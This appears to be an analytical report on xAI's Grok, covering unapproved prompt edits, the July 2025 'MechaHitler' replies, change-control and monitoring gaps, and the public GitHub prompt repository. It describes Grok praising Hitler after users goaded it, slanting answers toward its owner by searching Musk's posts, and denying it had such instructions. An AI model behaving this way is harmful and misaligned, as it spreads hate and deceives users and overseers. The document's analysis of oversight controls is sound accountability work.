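These figures assume that the program flags every bad answer and no good ones, but real checks make mistakes. If the program wrongly flags 1% of normal answers, a harmless edit has a 63% chance of at least one flag among 100 questions, and engineers would soon learn to ignore the alarm. Stopping the release only after three flags cuts false alarms to about 8%, and the test still has about a 94% chance of catching the edit that contaminates 5% of answers. That is a reasonable trade for an inexpensive check.

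The choice of test questions matters more than the arithmetic. Grok drifted furthest when the user's request was vague, so a test of precise questions could underestimate the rate users would encounter. The test should include posts followed only by "is this true?" The program must also check each answer to the end, because in one reply that TechCentral quotes, Grok compared switching business software to swapping a Lego castle for wooden blocks and only turned to South Africa a few sentences later.

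The February edit would have passed all of these checks because it affected only answers that drew on sources accusing Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation. The share of baseball answers it contaminated was therefore zero or very close to zero. When *p* is zero, the formula gives zero no matter how many questions are asked.

A test for that kind of edit needs questions about subjects that someone might want to slant, asked with search switched on, and the old prompt's answers for comparison. One user's question, "Who is the biggest disinformation spreader on X?", would have been a good choice. If the test contains three questions like it and the edit visibly changes each answer half the time, the probability of seeing at least one change is 1 − 0.5^3, or 87.5%. But someone has to think of the questions beforehand, and they would probably not include one about a little-known company or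 politician.

The program can show that Grok used to name Musk and no longer does, but it cannot determine whether that is a fault. The employee who added the line wanted the answer to change and would have considered the test successful, so someone else has to review the difference and object.

### The controls applied to both edits

The table is based on the assumptions that xAI's reviewers let the February line through before it went live and that the May edit bypassed review. The first assumption is the more likely reading of Babuschkin's account.

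| Control | February edit | May edit |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege on the live service | No effect, because the line came through a normal release | Would have stopped it if the author's job did not require live access |
| Second approval by someone who must read each prompt change separately | Would probably have stopped it | Would probably have stopped it, if the live system enforced the approval |
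| Automatic block on unapproved text | No effect, because the text had approval | Would have stopped it |
| Test with 100 unrelated questions | Would have missed it | Would probably have detected it, if no text could go live without the test |
| Test with questions about Musk and Trump, compared with earlier answers | Would probably have detected it | Would probably have detected it, on the same condition |
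| Logged emergency access | No effect | Would have recorded it and alerted other staff, if the author used this route |
| Comparison of running text with approved text | No effect, because they matched | Would have detected it, within minutes if the check ran constantly |
| Record of changes | Would only have recorded it | Would only have recorded it |
| Rollback | Would have shortened it once somebody noticed | Would have shortened it once somebody noticed |

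If reviewers saw the February edit only after it went live, the automatic block would have stopped that edit too, and most of the February column would look like the May column.

On the likelier reading, the two edits call for different remedies. An automated check could have stopped the May edit, because software can tell whether a change has been approved. The February edit had approval, so the only good defense was a reviewer who read the sentence and was willing to reject it. A reviewer from the same team, tired of the same screenshots, might have agreed with the edit. An optional NIST rule requires security and privacy specialists in the group that approves changes, because they may notice side effects that others overlook. For a chatbot that answers political questions, the equivalent would be a reviewer whose job is to look for slant and who does not answer to the product's managers.

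### Insider access at Twitter

X had similar problems when it was called Twitter. On 15 July 2020, hackers took over the accounts of public figures and cryptocurrency firms. They had telephoned Twitter employees and gained their trust by claiming to work in the company's IT department, according to Alicyn Cooley's piece for New York University's law school. The National Law Review reports that they then targeted employees with more privileges, whose internal tools could take over well-known accounts. New York's financial regulator called the hackers unsophisticated and attributed much of their success to weak internal security. Twitter had gone seven months without a chief information security officer.

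The hackers were outsiders, but they used employees' access, so Google counts stolen logins as part of insider risk. Requiring a second approval helps against both stolen logins and careless engineers because one person's access is not enough to make a change. The case also shows that a change log identifies only the account that made a change, so investigators still have to establish who was using it.

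The takeovers were one of the main reasons Twitter hired Peiter Zatko, a well-known security expert, as its head of security. It fired him in January 2022, and later that year he sent the US authorities a long disclosure about the company. One risk it describes resembles the May edit. CNN (2022) reported that after the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, Zatko worried that someone inside Twitter who sympathized with the rioters might manipulate the platform. He tried to restrict engineers' access to the production environment, meaning the live service and its settings. According to the disclosure, as quoted in Malwarebytes' *Twitter security under scrutiny after former executive turns whistleblower*, protecting it was impossible: "All engineers had access. There was no logging of who went into the environment".

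Zatko told the Senate in September 2022 that more than 4,000 engineers had access to user data and that engineers could "tweet as anybody", according to *Twitter Whistleblower* (2022), from Senator Josh Hawley's office. Whistleblower Network News' *A Company Driven by Crises* reports that he also testified that Twitter, unusually, had no staging environment, a separate copy of a service where engineers try out changes. A senator later asked in writing whether the company could tell if an employee had misused access to its main systems. Zatko replied "In general no" in *Questions for the Record* (2022), explaining that whenever he had needed to know who had accessed something, staff told him there was no way to find out.

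Twitter rejected his claims as inaccurate, Caplin News reported, and said it had fired him for poor performance. He had an obvious reason to resent the company, but he repeated his main claims to a Senate committee, and the regulator had already found weak internal security in 2020.

If Zatko was right, Twitter lacked nearly every control in the table: limits on live access, a test environment, and a log of who had done what. Twitter's case makes it easier to believe that a large technology company could leave its live service open to so many of its staff, but it isn't evidence about xAI's systems three years later. xAI could at least give an approximate time for the May edit, which suggests that it had some record to consult.

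### What the controls cannot do about an owner

Each of these controls leaves the important decisions to the company. NIST's catalogue has blanks marked "organization-defined" for who approves changes, the conditions for an override and the frequency of checks. xAI could name Musk as the approving authority and still comply. Under SLSA, the organization that owns a repository alone determines the process for changing it, and its administrators can modify the security policies. Google requires a review for any change to a service's policy, which prevents an engineer from loosening the rules in order to get around them, but does not bind the executives who choose the reviewers.

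If Musk wanted a sentence in Grok's prompt, he could have it proposed in the usual way and tell an employee to approve it. The deployment system would find the approval, and the running text would match the approved text. A reviewer could refuse, and with dual authorization that refusal would block the change until Musk found someone else willing to approve it.

The controls would still make such an order harder to hide. At least one other person would know about it, and a tamper-resistant record, which a court could later demand, would show who proposed the sentence and who accepted it. The company would also find it awkward to call an edit unauthorized when the record showed two approvals.

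Stronger limits on an owner have to come from people he can't dismiss. In his written answers, Zatko said one-time fines had not changed how Twitter's executives behaved on privacy and security, because management and investors could treat them as exceptions. Continuing fines tied to revenue worked much better, he wrote, as did exclusion from a market, personal liability for executives, and audits by outside firms that Twitter neither hired nor paid.

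That list is harder to apply to a chatbot's political instructions than to stolen data. A government that could punish a company for the wording of a prompt could also press for wording it liked, and the February edit protected the sitting US president. An outside auditor could avoid most of this problem by checking only whether the running prompt matches the approved one, whether the change records are complete, and whose names are on them.

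## From July 2025 to 2026: whether the promised safeguards worked

On 15 May 2025, xAI promised mandatory review of prompt changes and a round-the-clock monitoring team. On 8 July, the @grok bot praised Adolf Hitler in public replies on X and called itself "MechaHitler", the name of a video game character.

### Two changes in two days

On Friday 4 July Musk announced that Grok had improved "significantly" and that users should notice a difference, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). Gizmodo describes the update as an attempt to correct what Musk called a "center-left bias". Over the weekend xAI added instructions to the system prompt for Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided that the evidence supported them, and to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased".

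NPR dates these lines to Sunday 6 July. In *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025), Lucas Hansen, a programmer and co-founder of the AI education nonprofit CivAI, dates them to Monday. Time zones may explain the difference, because a change made late on Sunday in California would have fallen on Monday in the eastern states.

The previous prompt had instructed Grok not to defer automatically to mainstream authority or media. The new version, which Hansen considered more aggressive, instructed Grok to presume bias. Users soon noticed a shift. In one reply, Grok wrote that electing more Democrats "would be detrimental", cited the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, and recommended "needed reforms like Project 2025".

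The second change went live at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on Monday 7 July. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), xAI later described it as an update to "an upstream code path", meaning software that runs before the model writes a reply.

On Tuesday the replies became far worse. In one widely viewed thread, Grok claimed to identify a woman in a screenshot and accused her of celebrating the deaths of white children in that month's Texas floods. It then remarked on the Jewish surname of the account it had tagged: "Every damn time, as they say." NPR found a TikTok video from 2021, four years before the floods, that appears to be the source of the screenshot, and the tagged account seemed to have no connection to the woman. Neo-Nazi accounts goaded the bot into recommending a second Holocaust, and other users got it to write violent rape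 stories. That day xAI removed the "politically incorrect" line and stopped the bot from replying.

### The three lines xAI blamed

xAI published its explanation late on Friday 11 July in California, when it was already 12 July further east. It wrote that the upstream update was the root cause and "independent of the underlying language model", in the text that KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) prints. The update had brought back a set of "deprecated" instructions. Programmers call something deprecated when they have marked it as obsolete but not yet deleted it. For 16 hours, Grok therefore followed sentences that xAI thought it had retired.

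After running ablations, which meant removing lines from the instructions and retesting the model, xAI named three lines as the cause. The first told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The second told it to understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in its response. The third told it to reply "just like a human", keep the reply engaging and not repeat what the post already contained.

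All three lines look fairly harmless in isolation. Their combined effect is easier to see in a thread started by Andrew Torba, the founder of Gab, a social network known for extremist content. A user asked Grok which 20th-century figure was best suited to deal with "this problem", meaning Jewish people, and Grok answered "Adolf Hitler, no question." The first line had removed a reason to hold back, the second called for matching the tone of the conversation, which was antisemitic, and the third pushed Grok to add something new and engaging.

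Musk had given a shorter explanation on 9 July, when he wrote that Grok was "too compliant to user prompts". That fits the replies that neo-Nazis coaxed out of it, but it fits others less well, because Engadget reports that the bot sometimes produced Nazi references unprompted. Grok's compliance was also tied to xAI's instructions, since a bot instructed to mirror a thread will seem compliant with the users in it.

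Ablations, which remove a line and test the model again, can show that the line was necessary for a fault, but not that it was sufficient. Suppose Grok praised Hitler only when its input contained both the restored lines and the weekend's "politically incorrect" line. Removing either would stop the behavior, so a company that tested only the restored lines would blame those. The published passages don't report how often Grok gave bad replies with each line removed, so outsiders can't check for such combinations.

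Ian Bicking's objection, that a small prompt change does not turn other companies' models into Nazis, is therefore hard to reconcile with xAI's phrase "independent of the underlying language model". Willison published the objection before xAI named its three lines, but it applies equally to them. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that a chatbot might be capable of such replies because developers first train language models on unfiltered internet text, which includes plenty of antisemitism. Hall said that chatbots before late 2022 repeatedly produced hate speech. Users baited Microsoft's chatbot Tay into praising Hitler less than a day after its release in 2016. OpenAI has since employed large numbers of often low-paid workers to remove toxic material from its training data. If such work protects other models, xAI had either done less of it or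 done it less well.

The word "deprecated" raises a further doubt, because the retired lines had presumably been in use before. If Grok did not praise Hitler then, something else must have changed since, such as the model, the rest of the prompt or the number of people trying to provoke it.

xAI is probably right about the trigger. The weekend's lines had been live for a day or more before the upstream update, and the complaints that Quiroz-Gutierrez collected from that period were about a conservative slant. But the company did not explain why a few old sentences about tone and offense were enough to make its model recommend Hitler.

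### A change that nobody called unauthorized

In February and May, xAI said that someone had changed the prompt without permission. In July it blamed old code and did not accuse an employee or claim that anyone had bypassed its review.

Somebody with authority almost certainly approved the lines added that weekend, since Musk had announced the update himself and xAI kept the new wording until the scandal. The promised review would have required a second person to agree to the change, but it could not ensure that this person had good judgment. A reviewer who disliked the line about the media would also have had to object to something the company's owner had publicly demanded.

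The upstream update exposed a gap in xAI's promise that employees would be unable to "modify the prompt without review". An engineer can alter Grok's instructions without touching the prompt file by changing the code that assembles its input. A colleague reviewing that change might see only the code, not the resulting instructions. xAI wrote that the update incorporated the old instructions "unexpectedly", which suggests that nobody had read the complete text before it went live.

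An automatic comparison of the approved text with the text in use would have caught the retired lines within minutes if it had covered everything in Grok's input. xAI either had no such check, limited it to the prompt file, or did not act on its result.

Afterwards, xAI said it had deleted the deprecated code and "refactored the entire system", meaning it had restructured the software. That should stop these lines from returning. Engadget's long extracts from the statement do not mention a new approval step.

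A later lawsuit also concerns instructions that the company itself allegedly chose. In March 2026, the law firm Lieff Cabraser (2026) sued xAI on behalf of three victims whose real photographs had been used to produce child sexual abuse material with Grok. The complaint alleges that xAI configured the system prompt to assume "good intent" when users wrote "teenage" or "girl". The plaintiffs' lawyers have an incentive to describe the prompt as unfavorably as possible. If the allegation is accurate, requiring a second signature on prompt changes would not have protected the victims, because xAI had chosen the instruction as company policy.

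### Sixteen hours

The July failure was also a test of the monitoring team.

| Pacific time | Hours since the update | Event |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 7 July, about 11 p.m. | 0 | The upstream update goes live |
| Tuesday 8 July, 7:53 a.m. | 9 | Fortune publishes Quiroz-Gutierrez's article on the rightward tilt |
| Tuesday, by noon | 13 at most | xAI observes the bad replies |
| Tuesday, about 3 p.m. | 16 | xAI disables the bot's replies |
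| Tuesday, 6:08 p.m. | 19 | Bloomberg reports that xAI is removing posts |

Gold reports in *xAI issues lengthy apology for violent and antisemitic Grok social media posts* that the bot stayed off until Saturday, when xAI switched it back on as it issued the apology. Users could still talk to Grok privately in the meantime.

The July fault lasted about 16 hours, compared with roughly eight for the May edit. At the rate in Bobek and colleagues' spring sample, the bot would have written about 3,600 replies in that time, most of them presumably harmless. Much of the fault occurred overnight in the United States, but xAI had promised a team that worked around the clock. Users also reported tirades in languages other than English, Turkey blocked some access to Grok, and Poland planned to report xAI to the European Commission.

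xAI gave two descriptions of how it found out. In its explanation of 12 July, it wrote that "we observed undesired responses" on the morning of 8 July and began investigating at once. On the evening of the incident itself, it had written that it took action "since being made aware of the content", and it thanked "the millions of users on X" for helping it identify problems quickly, as Bloomberg Government's *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts* (2025) quotes. The two descriptions are compatible if users raised the alarm and staff then looked for themselves. A company whose own monitors had found the problem would be unlikely to say that it had been "made aware".

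Neither statement, as the press quoted it, mentions the monitoring team. The team may not have existed yet, or it may have missed the replies. If it spotted them on Tuesday morning, even as late as noon, xAI still took at least three hours to switch the bot off. The company may have spent some of that time on the wrong fix, since it removed the "politically incorrect" line on Tuesday but blamed different lines when it published its findings.

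Anyone on duty with the authority to switch off the bot could have done so after reading a handful of its replies, without knowing the cause. Musk had weakened this kind of oversight elsewhere in his group by cutting much of Twitter's trust and safety staff after he bought the company, as NPR notes.

On Tuesday night xAI added another safeguard, saying it had taken action "to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X". This implies a filter that blocks a finished reply before anyone can read it. Such a filter is a sensible precaution because it works the same way whether the fault lies in a prompt, old code or the model. Its introduction in July also suggests that xAI previously had no effective check on Grok's replies before they were posted.

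### Grok 4 looks up its owner's opinions

xAI released Grok 4 on the night of 9 July, the day after it had silenced the bot. Willison soon found that on controversial questions the new model sometimes searched X for Musk's posts before it answered. One search was limited to Musk's account and to posts mentioning Israel, Palestine, Hamas or Gaza. "It's extraordinary," he told the Associated Press, because users could watch Grok look up Musk's views as part of its research.

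xAI explained the behavior in a post that Willison recorded on 15 July. When a user asked "What do you think?", the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions of its own. It also knew that xAI had made it, so it searched for what the company or Musk had said, in order to "align itself with the company".

If that explanation is right, no employee had told Grok to consult Musk, and there was no edit to review. The behavior could still tilt Grok's answers in Musk's favor, much as the February edit was meant to. Controls on who may change a prompt don't prevent a preference that comes from the model's knowledge of who built it. Only tests of the model's answers would reveal that preference, and xAI had evidently not run enough of them before the release.

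xAI wrote that it had "spotted" the problem, but the Associated Press had already reported it by 12 July. The company's fix was another prompt change. The new line told Grok that its responses "must stem from your independent analysis", and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

This was xAI's best response of the year. Within six days of the release, it had described the cause, changed the instructions and told people where to read them. But xAI had again relied on outsiders to find the fault, or at least had not announced it before they did.

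### November 2025 to October 2026

In November 2025, Grok went through a period of praising Musk extravagantly. *'I Want Everything Completely Uncensored'* (Novak, 2026) recalls that it called him smarter than Albert Einstein and fitter than the basketball player LeBron James. In the same passage, Novak writes that Musk has "tinkered with Grok", but he does not trace the praise to a prompt change. He also does not say how long the episode lasted or who first noticed it, and he does not include any explanation from xAI.

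The praise is therefore weak evidence about the safeguards. Because it favored Musk, as the February edit did, it is natural to suspect an instruction from inside the company. But Grok 4's searches show that the model could lean toward its owner without being told to. Training could also have produced the praise, as could leading questions from users testing how far Grok would go.

In March 2026, X urgently investigated Grok after it generated racist and hateful posts, according to *X Investigates Grok Chatbot for Generating Racist and Offensive Posts*, an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents. The posts came "in response to user prompts", which suggests user provocation more than a planted instruction. But the entry is a short machine-written summary that doesn't include the cause, how long the behavior lasted, who reported it first or what X concluded, so a prompt change remains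 possible.

The entry is more informative about the July 2025 filter, which let at least some hate speech through if xAI was still using it. X and xAI belonged to the same group, so one part of Musk's business was investigating another.

Novak mainly covers complaints about Grok to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. The agency had 873 complaints that mentioned the chatbot and released 153. Several users accused Grok of racial bias. One subscriber from Minnesota wrote in May 2026 that nearly every video request had suddenly begun to fail moderation. The subscriber then repeated requests that had worked before, with the same images and wording, and Grok rejected all of them.

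Gizmodo could not verify the complaints. If this one is accurate, xAI changed the rules of the live service without telling its paying customers, and a customer found out by comparing new results with old ones. The Decoder discovered Grok's softer answers about Musk in much the same way in April 2025. The new rules may well have been an improvement, given the lawsuits over sexual images, but the customer could not tell who had changed them or why.

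The clearest recent test took place in public on 16 October 2026, when Julie Menin, the speaker of the New York City Council, told a SpaceX representative that she had used Grok to create a sexualized image of herself "within seconds". She asked how that was possible if Grok had the strict controls the company described. The representative, Gabriela Castillo Madrid, answered that the safety team "could look into that specific instance", according to The Riverdale Press' *'Unable to produce answers to basic questions'* (2026).

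No one has suggested that a changed prompt made this possible, and xAI's monitoring promise covered the bot's answers, not images. But the exchange took place 17 months after the company promised to catch bad output itself, and it learned of this example from a politician with no special access. Monitoring is also harder for xAI than for most of its competitors because some of its products are supposed to be offensive, so staff who read a crude reply must first work out whether the product has malfunctioned. PC Gamer's *SpaceX has listed Grok's 'spicy' mode as a risk* quotes SpaceX telling investors that certain modes are designed to give "less reserved or irreverent outputs".

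### Evidence from inside the company

xAI did not attribute the July failures to an unapproved edit, and the accounts of the later incidents do not mention one either. A working barrier against such edits would produce that record. So would a company that had stopped announcing them, or one whose employees had simply left the prompt alone. Telling these apart requires evidence from people who can see xAI's systems.

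In its 2026 prospectus, SpaceX listed prompts among the parts of its AI that "may be flawed", and warned that such faults may not be easy to detect. Lawyers write such warnings to cover every conceivable problem, so this one is not an admission that the prompts were flawed. The prospectus was more specific about the takeover of xAI in February 2026. SpaceX said it had to give the AI business a management team, an organizational structure and "controls and procedures appropriate for a larger organization like ours", and added, "Many of these steps are not yet complete."

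That admission came about a year after the May edit. The passage does not specify which controls were missing, and many of them probably concerned accounting or hiring. Even so, the admission is hard to reconcile with the idea that xAI had fixed its internal rules in the summer of 2025. SpaceX also listed insiders among those who could disrupt its computer systems or access them without authorization.

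The prospectus is much clearer about the limits on Musk. After the share sale he would be chief executive, chief technical officer and chairman. He would hold a majority of the votes and could elect the entire board, and only holders of a special class of shares, most of which he owned, could remove him. SpaceX also planned to use exemptions from the requirement to have fully independent committees for pay and for choosing directors. An engineer who refused to approve a sentence Musk wanted in Grok's prompt could therefore appeal only to people whose positions depended on Musk.

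Devin Kim, the former xAI engineer who sued the company in June 2026, is the best-placed witness to have spoken publicly. Kim "directly built the systems used for Grok's training and development", according to Kim's testimony to the New York City Council, reported by Kang. Kim also testified that a superior had called AI safety work useless because AI would kill everyone anyway. The complaint, quoted in Claims Journal, alleges that xAI's neglect of safety "virtually guaranteed" that the company would break the law, including by fomenting discrimination.

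According to a Ukrainian summary by Сизов (2026), *xAI звільнила інженера, що підняв тривогу щодо безпеки Grok*, the complaint presents the "MechaHitler" incident of July 2025 as proof that Kim's warnings were right, and states that Kim then worked on reassessing Grok's political bias and discriminatory tendencies. If so, xAI went beyond deleting old code by having a senior engineer test how the model behaved, which would be to its credit. But Kim lost the job in September, about two months after the incident, and press accounts of the complaint do not report whether anyone continued the work.

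Kim's allegations need support from documents or other witnesses, because Kim is seeking damages and now leads the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers Kim describes. Neither xAI nor SpaceX immediately responded to Reuters' questions about the lawsuit. The reported claims cover testing and guardrails, but not who could change Grok's live prompt or whether the system would have stopped an engineer who tried to change it alone.

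SpaceX had a chance to answer that question under oath before the New York City Council. *Elon Musk's SpaceX testifies at NYC Council meeting on AI safety* (CBS News, 2026) reports that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic sent representatives to the council's first hearing on 5 October 2026, but SpaceX stayed away and testified on 16 October only after a subpoena. Carmen De La Rosa, who chairs the council's technology committee, complained afterwards that AI companies as a group had been unable to answer basic questions about guardrails and whistleblower protection. The published accounts of the hearing do not record anyone asking SpaceX how many people can edit Grok's instructions or who has to approve an edit.

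## The prompts xAI published on GitHub, May 2025 to 2026

xAI promised three remedies in May 2025, but outsiders could directly inspect only one, the publication of Grok's prompts. The company put the prompts in a public GitHub repository called grok-prompts. A repository is a folder of files with a dated record of every saved change, or commit, showing the exact words added or removed. For about six months, grok-prompts was the best available record of the instructions xAI gave Grok, though it was incomplete.

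### The first release

xAI posted the first files by 16 May, two days after the South Africa replies. They covered the chat assistant, DeepSearch, Grok Explain and the @grok bot. Volcengine gives the name of the assistant's file as `grok3_official0330_p1.j2`. The digits probably stand for 30 March, in which case xAI had written the text weeks before the scandal.

The instruction to be "extremely skeptical" attracted the most notice, and *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts* put it directly under its headline. Publishing the prompts revealed wording that xAI had chosen itself, which an inquiry into one rogue edit would have missed.

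xAI chose the GNU Affero General Public License for the files. Anyone who builds on them must release the result under the same terms, even if they only offer it as an online service, as SourcePulse's *grok-prompts* explains. That sounds like a guarantee of openness, but it puts no such duty on xAI, because a copyright owner doesn't need a license to use its own text. xAI could run an entirely different prompt and keep it private without breaking the license.

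The company had also promised that the public could comment on every change. On GitHub, a user can do this by opening an issue, which is a comment or complaint, or a pull request, which proposes new wording for the owner to accept or reject. In September 2026, SpaceXAI's GitHub page showed 66 open issues and 27 open pull requests for grok-prompts. SourcePulse had rated the project's responsiveness "Inactive" that spring, and there is little sign that staff were still answering comments.

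xAI was not the first leading AI company to publish its system prompts, although Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* described it that way. Anthropic has published the prompts for Claude's website and phone apps since August 2024, according to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that compares AI companies' safety practices. Anthropic also committed to logging changes to them. The published prompts leave out the descriptions of Claude's tools and do not cover the API, the connection through which other companies' software uses the model. xAI eventually went further on the API by posting the text it inserts there. The institute found no comparable openness at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or three Chinese developers.

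The institute's entry on xAI wrongly dates the instruction about Musk and Trump to February 2024, a year before Grok 3 came out. Nolan's article on the instruction appeared on 24 February 2025.

There is little evidence for a story from the launch that xAI briefly accepted an outsider's joke edit putting "white genocide" back into the prompt. On Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, one reader remarked that the files hardly mentioned South Africa, and another replied with a link to pull request 3. A copy of the discussion survives on frontpage. The link suggests that somebody proposed such an edit, but anyone with a GitHub account can propose one, and xAI's acceptance of it remains unconfirmed. Accepting it would have been embarrassing so soon after the promise of stricter review. It would have changed Grok's behavior only if the live service took its prompt from GitHub, and the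 events of July suggest that it did not.

### Grok 4's searches for Musk's opinions

The prompts on GitHub were most useful on 15 July 2025, when xAI used them to show how it had tried to stop Grok 4 from looking up Musk's views.

SpaceDaily carried an AFP report describing the searches. When one user demanded a one-word answer on which side Grok supported in the conflict between Israel and Palestine, Grok read Musk's posts on the subject before replying. Asked about the New York mayoral election, it studied the polls, then turned to Musk's posts and noted that the latest ones did not mention the race. It then tried to work out what he would think, writing in an "analysis of candidate alignment" that Zohran Mamdani's proposed $30 minimum wage "could conflict with Elon's vision".

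In AFP's tests, Grok looked up Musk's views only on some questions and usually did not cite him in the answer. When asked, Grok denied having instructions to do this. The denial is consistent with xAI's explanation, but a chatbot's statements about itself are weak evidence.

xAI's remedy was in two commits, which Willison linked to the same day. One added the instruction that answers must come from Grok's independent analysis. It continued: "If asked about such preferences, provide your own reasoned perspective." The other changed a separate file, `grok4_system_turn_prompt_v8.j2`, to stop Grok from learning its identity from the web, and ended by telling it to avoid searching in such cases. Somebody at xAI later added three words to that ending, "even when asked".

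Those three words suggest that users were still getting Grok to search for itself by asking it to, and that xAI noticed. The public history recorded this correction, which was so small that a company would be unlikely to issue a press statement about it. Because both versions of the prompt were available, an outsider could also ask the model the same question under each and see whether the line made any difference. The commits alone could not show that the searches had stopped.

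### The lines that never appeared

Three days before those commits, xAI's explanation of the Hitler replies had undermined the repository as a record of Grok's prompts. xAI named the sentences it held responsible, but Willison found that one of them, about not being afraid to offend people who are politically correct, did not appear in the published history.

People who relied on the repository had meanwhile been looking at the wrong text. On 10 July, Willison read the published prompt and guessed that the trouble came from two lines, one about media bias and one about politically incorrect claims. PolitiFact, the fact-checking site, also connected the episode with xAI's update of Grok's "publicly available instructions". Both inferences were reasonable given what xAI had published, but xAI attributed the fault to wording that wasn't in the repository.

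Willison inferred from the mismatch that staff were copying prompts to GitHub by hand, and he urged xAI to update the repository automatically whenever a new prompt went live. Hand copying is plausible, but under xAI's account the retired instructions could have been in the upstream code rather than the prompt file. In that case, GitHub's copy of the file could have been current and still lacked them.

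The "retired" sentences do not appear in the repository's history, where they would still be visible if xAI had published and later removed them. xAI therefore either stopped using them before the first release in May or used them afterwards without publishing them. The first possibility is innocent, but the second would mean that the repository was incomplete even before the July failure. xAI could settle this by saying when it retired the sentences, but there is no date in the published parts of its explanation.

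Other instructions reached the public by accident. 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* found that Grok's website was exposing the prompts for its characters, including a romantic anime companion called Ani and a therapist. xAI had told one persona to convince users of conspiracy theories, such as a "secret global cabal" that controls the world. The Future of Life Institute's list of what the repository covered includes no personas. That is a considerable omission for a company worried about hidden political instructions, even if users who choose a conspiracy character presumably know what they have chosen.

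### Replaying the old prompts

The New York Times used Grok's past system prompts to test its answers to 41 political questions for the investigation *How Elon Musk Is Remaking Grok in His Image*. The reporters took the questions from NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, and put them to Grok through the API, using a different past prompt each time. According to The Decoder, the earliest prompt they tested was from 16 May 2025. xAI first released its prompts on GitHub that day, so the reporters very likely got them from the repository.

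If the reporters used one model throughout, only the prompt varied in their test. Comparing Grok's posts from May and July would show the prompt's effect less clearly, since the news and users' questions might also have changed, or xAI might have retrained the model. Anyone can also repeat the test, provided that xAI still offers the model.

Under the prompt of 16 May, Grok declined to say which political side had been more violent, citing a lack of "neutral statistics", but in July it said the left had been. Its answer on the number of genders also changed, from "potentially infinite" on 8 July to two by 11 July, when it was calling the earlier idea "subjective fluff".

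Overall, xAI's updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions by 11 July, mostly those about government and the economy, according to a passage quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). The answers had moved to the left on about a third of the questions, mostly social ones such as abortion and discrimination. An instruction to distrust the media evidently doesn't push a model in one direction on every subject.

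That tally alone is weak evidence of an overall shift to the right. The smallest whole numbers that fit the description are 21 answers moving right and 14 moving left. If each of those 35 answers had been equally likely to move either way, at least 21 would have moved right about 16% of the time. The Times had more evidence than the tally, since it examined thousands of answers, according to WUSF (2025), and repeated answers can show that a shift on a particular question is more than random variation. The clustering by subject is also hard to attribute to chance.

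WUSF reports that when a user asked Grok for the greatest threat to Western civilization, it answered "misinformation and disinformation". Musk was displeased and said he would "fix that by morning". Grok's answer then became "low fertility rates", a favorite concern of his. This doesn't prove that the fix was a prompt edit, but it shows how quickly a complaint from Grok's owner could change its answer.

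The Times also tested a business version called "Unprompted Grok", which answered the same questions much more neutrally. The Decoder concludes that the slant on X resulted from deliberate editorial choices. That seems mostly right, though "unprompted" may be a slight exaggeration, because xAI later published text that it inserts into API requests. If xAI was already inserting text when the Times ran its tests, every version tested received at least a few words of instructions from xAI.

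The July mismatch is a more serious limit. Reporters who relied on GitHub could replay only the prompts xAI had posted. Their version of early July would have included the line about politically incorrect claims but not the retired sentences that xAI blamed for the Hitler replies. The experiment therefore measures the effect of the published prompts, which differed from the deployed prompt for 16 hours that July.

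The prompts on GitHub show that on 15 July, the day of the commits about Musk's opinions, xAI also restored an earlier prompt that allowed politically incorrect answers. xAI did not mention this change in the announcement that Willison reproduces, which discussed the surname problem and the searches for Musk's views.

### Ten months without an update

SpaceXAI's GitHub page, as it stood in September 2026, lists the last update to grok-prompts as 18 November 2025. Two other sources support this date. At the end of May 2026, SourcePulse listed the last commit as six months old, although the same page still described the repository as "actively updated". In January 2026, the Ars Technica article *Grok assumes users seeking images of underage girls have "good intent"* noted that xAI had last revised the published safety guidelines two months earlier.

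xAI had not abandoned GitHub. Staff updated three of its other repositories in August 2026 and three more on 10 September, including the code that ranks posts on X. The prompts had simply stopped changing in public.

The prompts probably kept changing in private, because xAI kept releasing new models. It released Grok 4.1 on 17 November, the day before the last commit, which may well have added that model's prompt. xAI later published the *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), a card for Grok 4.5 and the *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), dated 12 August. The Grok 3 prompt began by telling the model its name and version, and a similar line would have needed updating for each new model. Grok 4.20 is a better example of a broken promise than Grok 4.6, which xAI had not yet put into the consumer apps or on X in August. By April 2026, *System Prompts Leaks*, an unofficial collection, listed prompts for "Grok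 4.2" with several personalities. Outsiders were again relying on extracted prompts, as they had before May 2025.

xAI does not appear to have explained why it stopped updating the repository. Embarrassment is one possible motive, since the repository kept providing evidence against the company. For example, the Ars Technica article drew on published guidelines that strictly prohibited help with child sexual abuse material but also told Grok to "assume good intent" when users asked for images of young women. The same phrase appeared two months later in the lawsuit by Lieff Cabraser's clients. xAI had made its last commit before the article and the lawsuit, so they cannot have caused the halt, though they may have discouraged the company from resuming updates. Neglect would explain the facts equally well. If an employee had been copying the files by hand, the updates could have ended when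 that person changed jobs.

Readers on Hacker News had predicted something like this on the first day. Several recalled that Twitter had published its ranking algorithm with similar publicity and then not updated the code for nearly two years. One joked that the published prompts need not be "exactly what's in production". Another thought publishing the prompts was good and ethical, whatever one's opinion of Musk, and hoped competitors would do the same.

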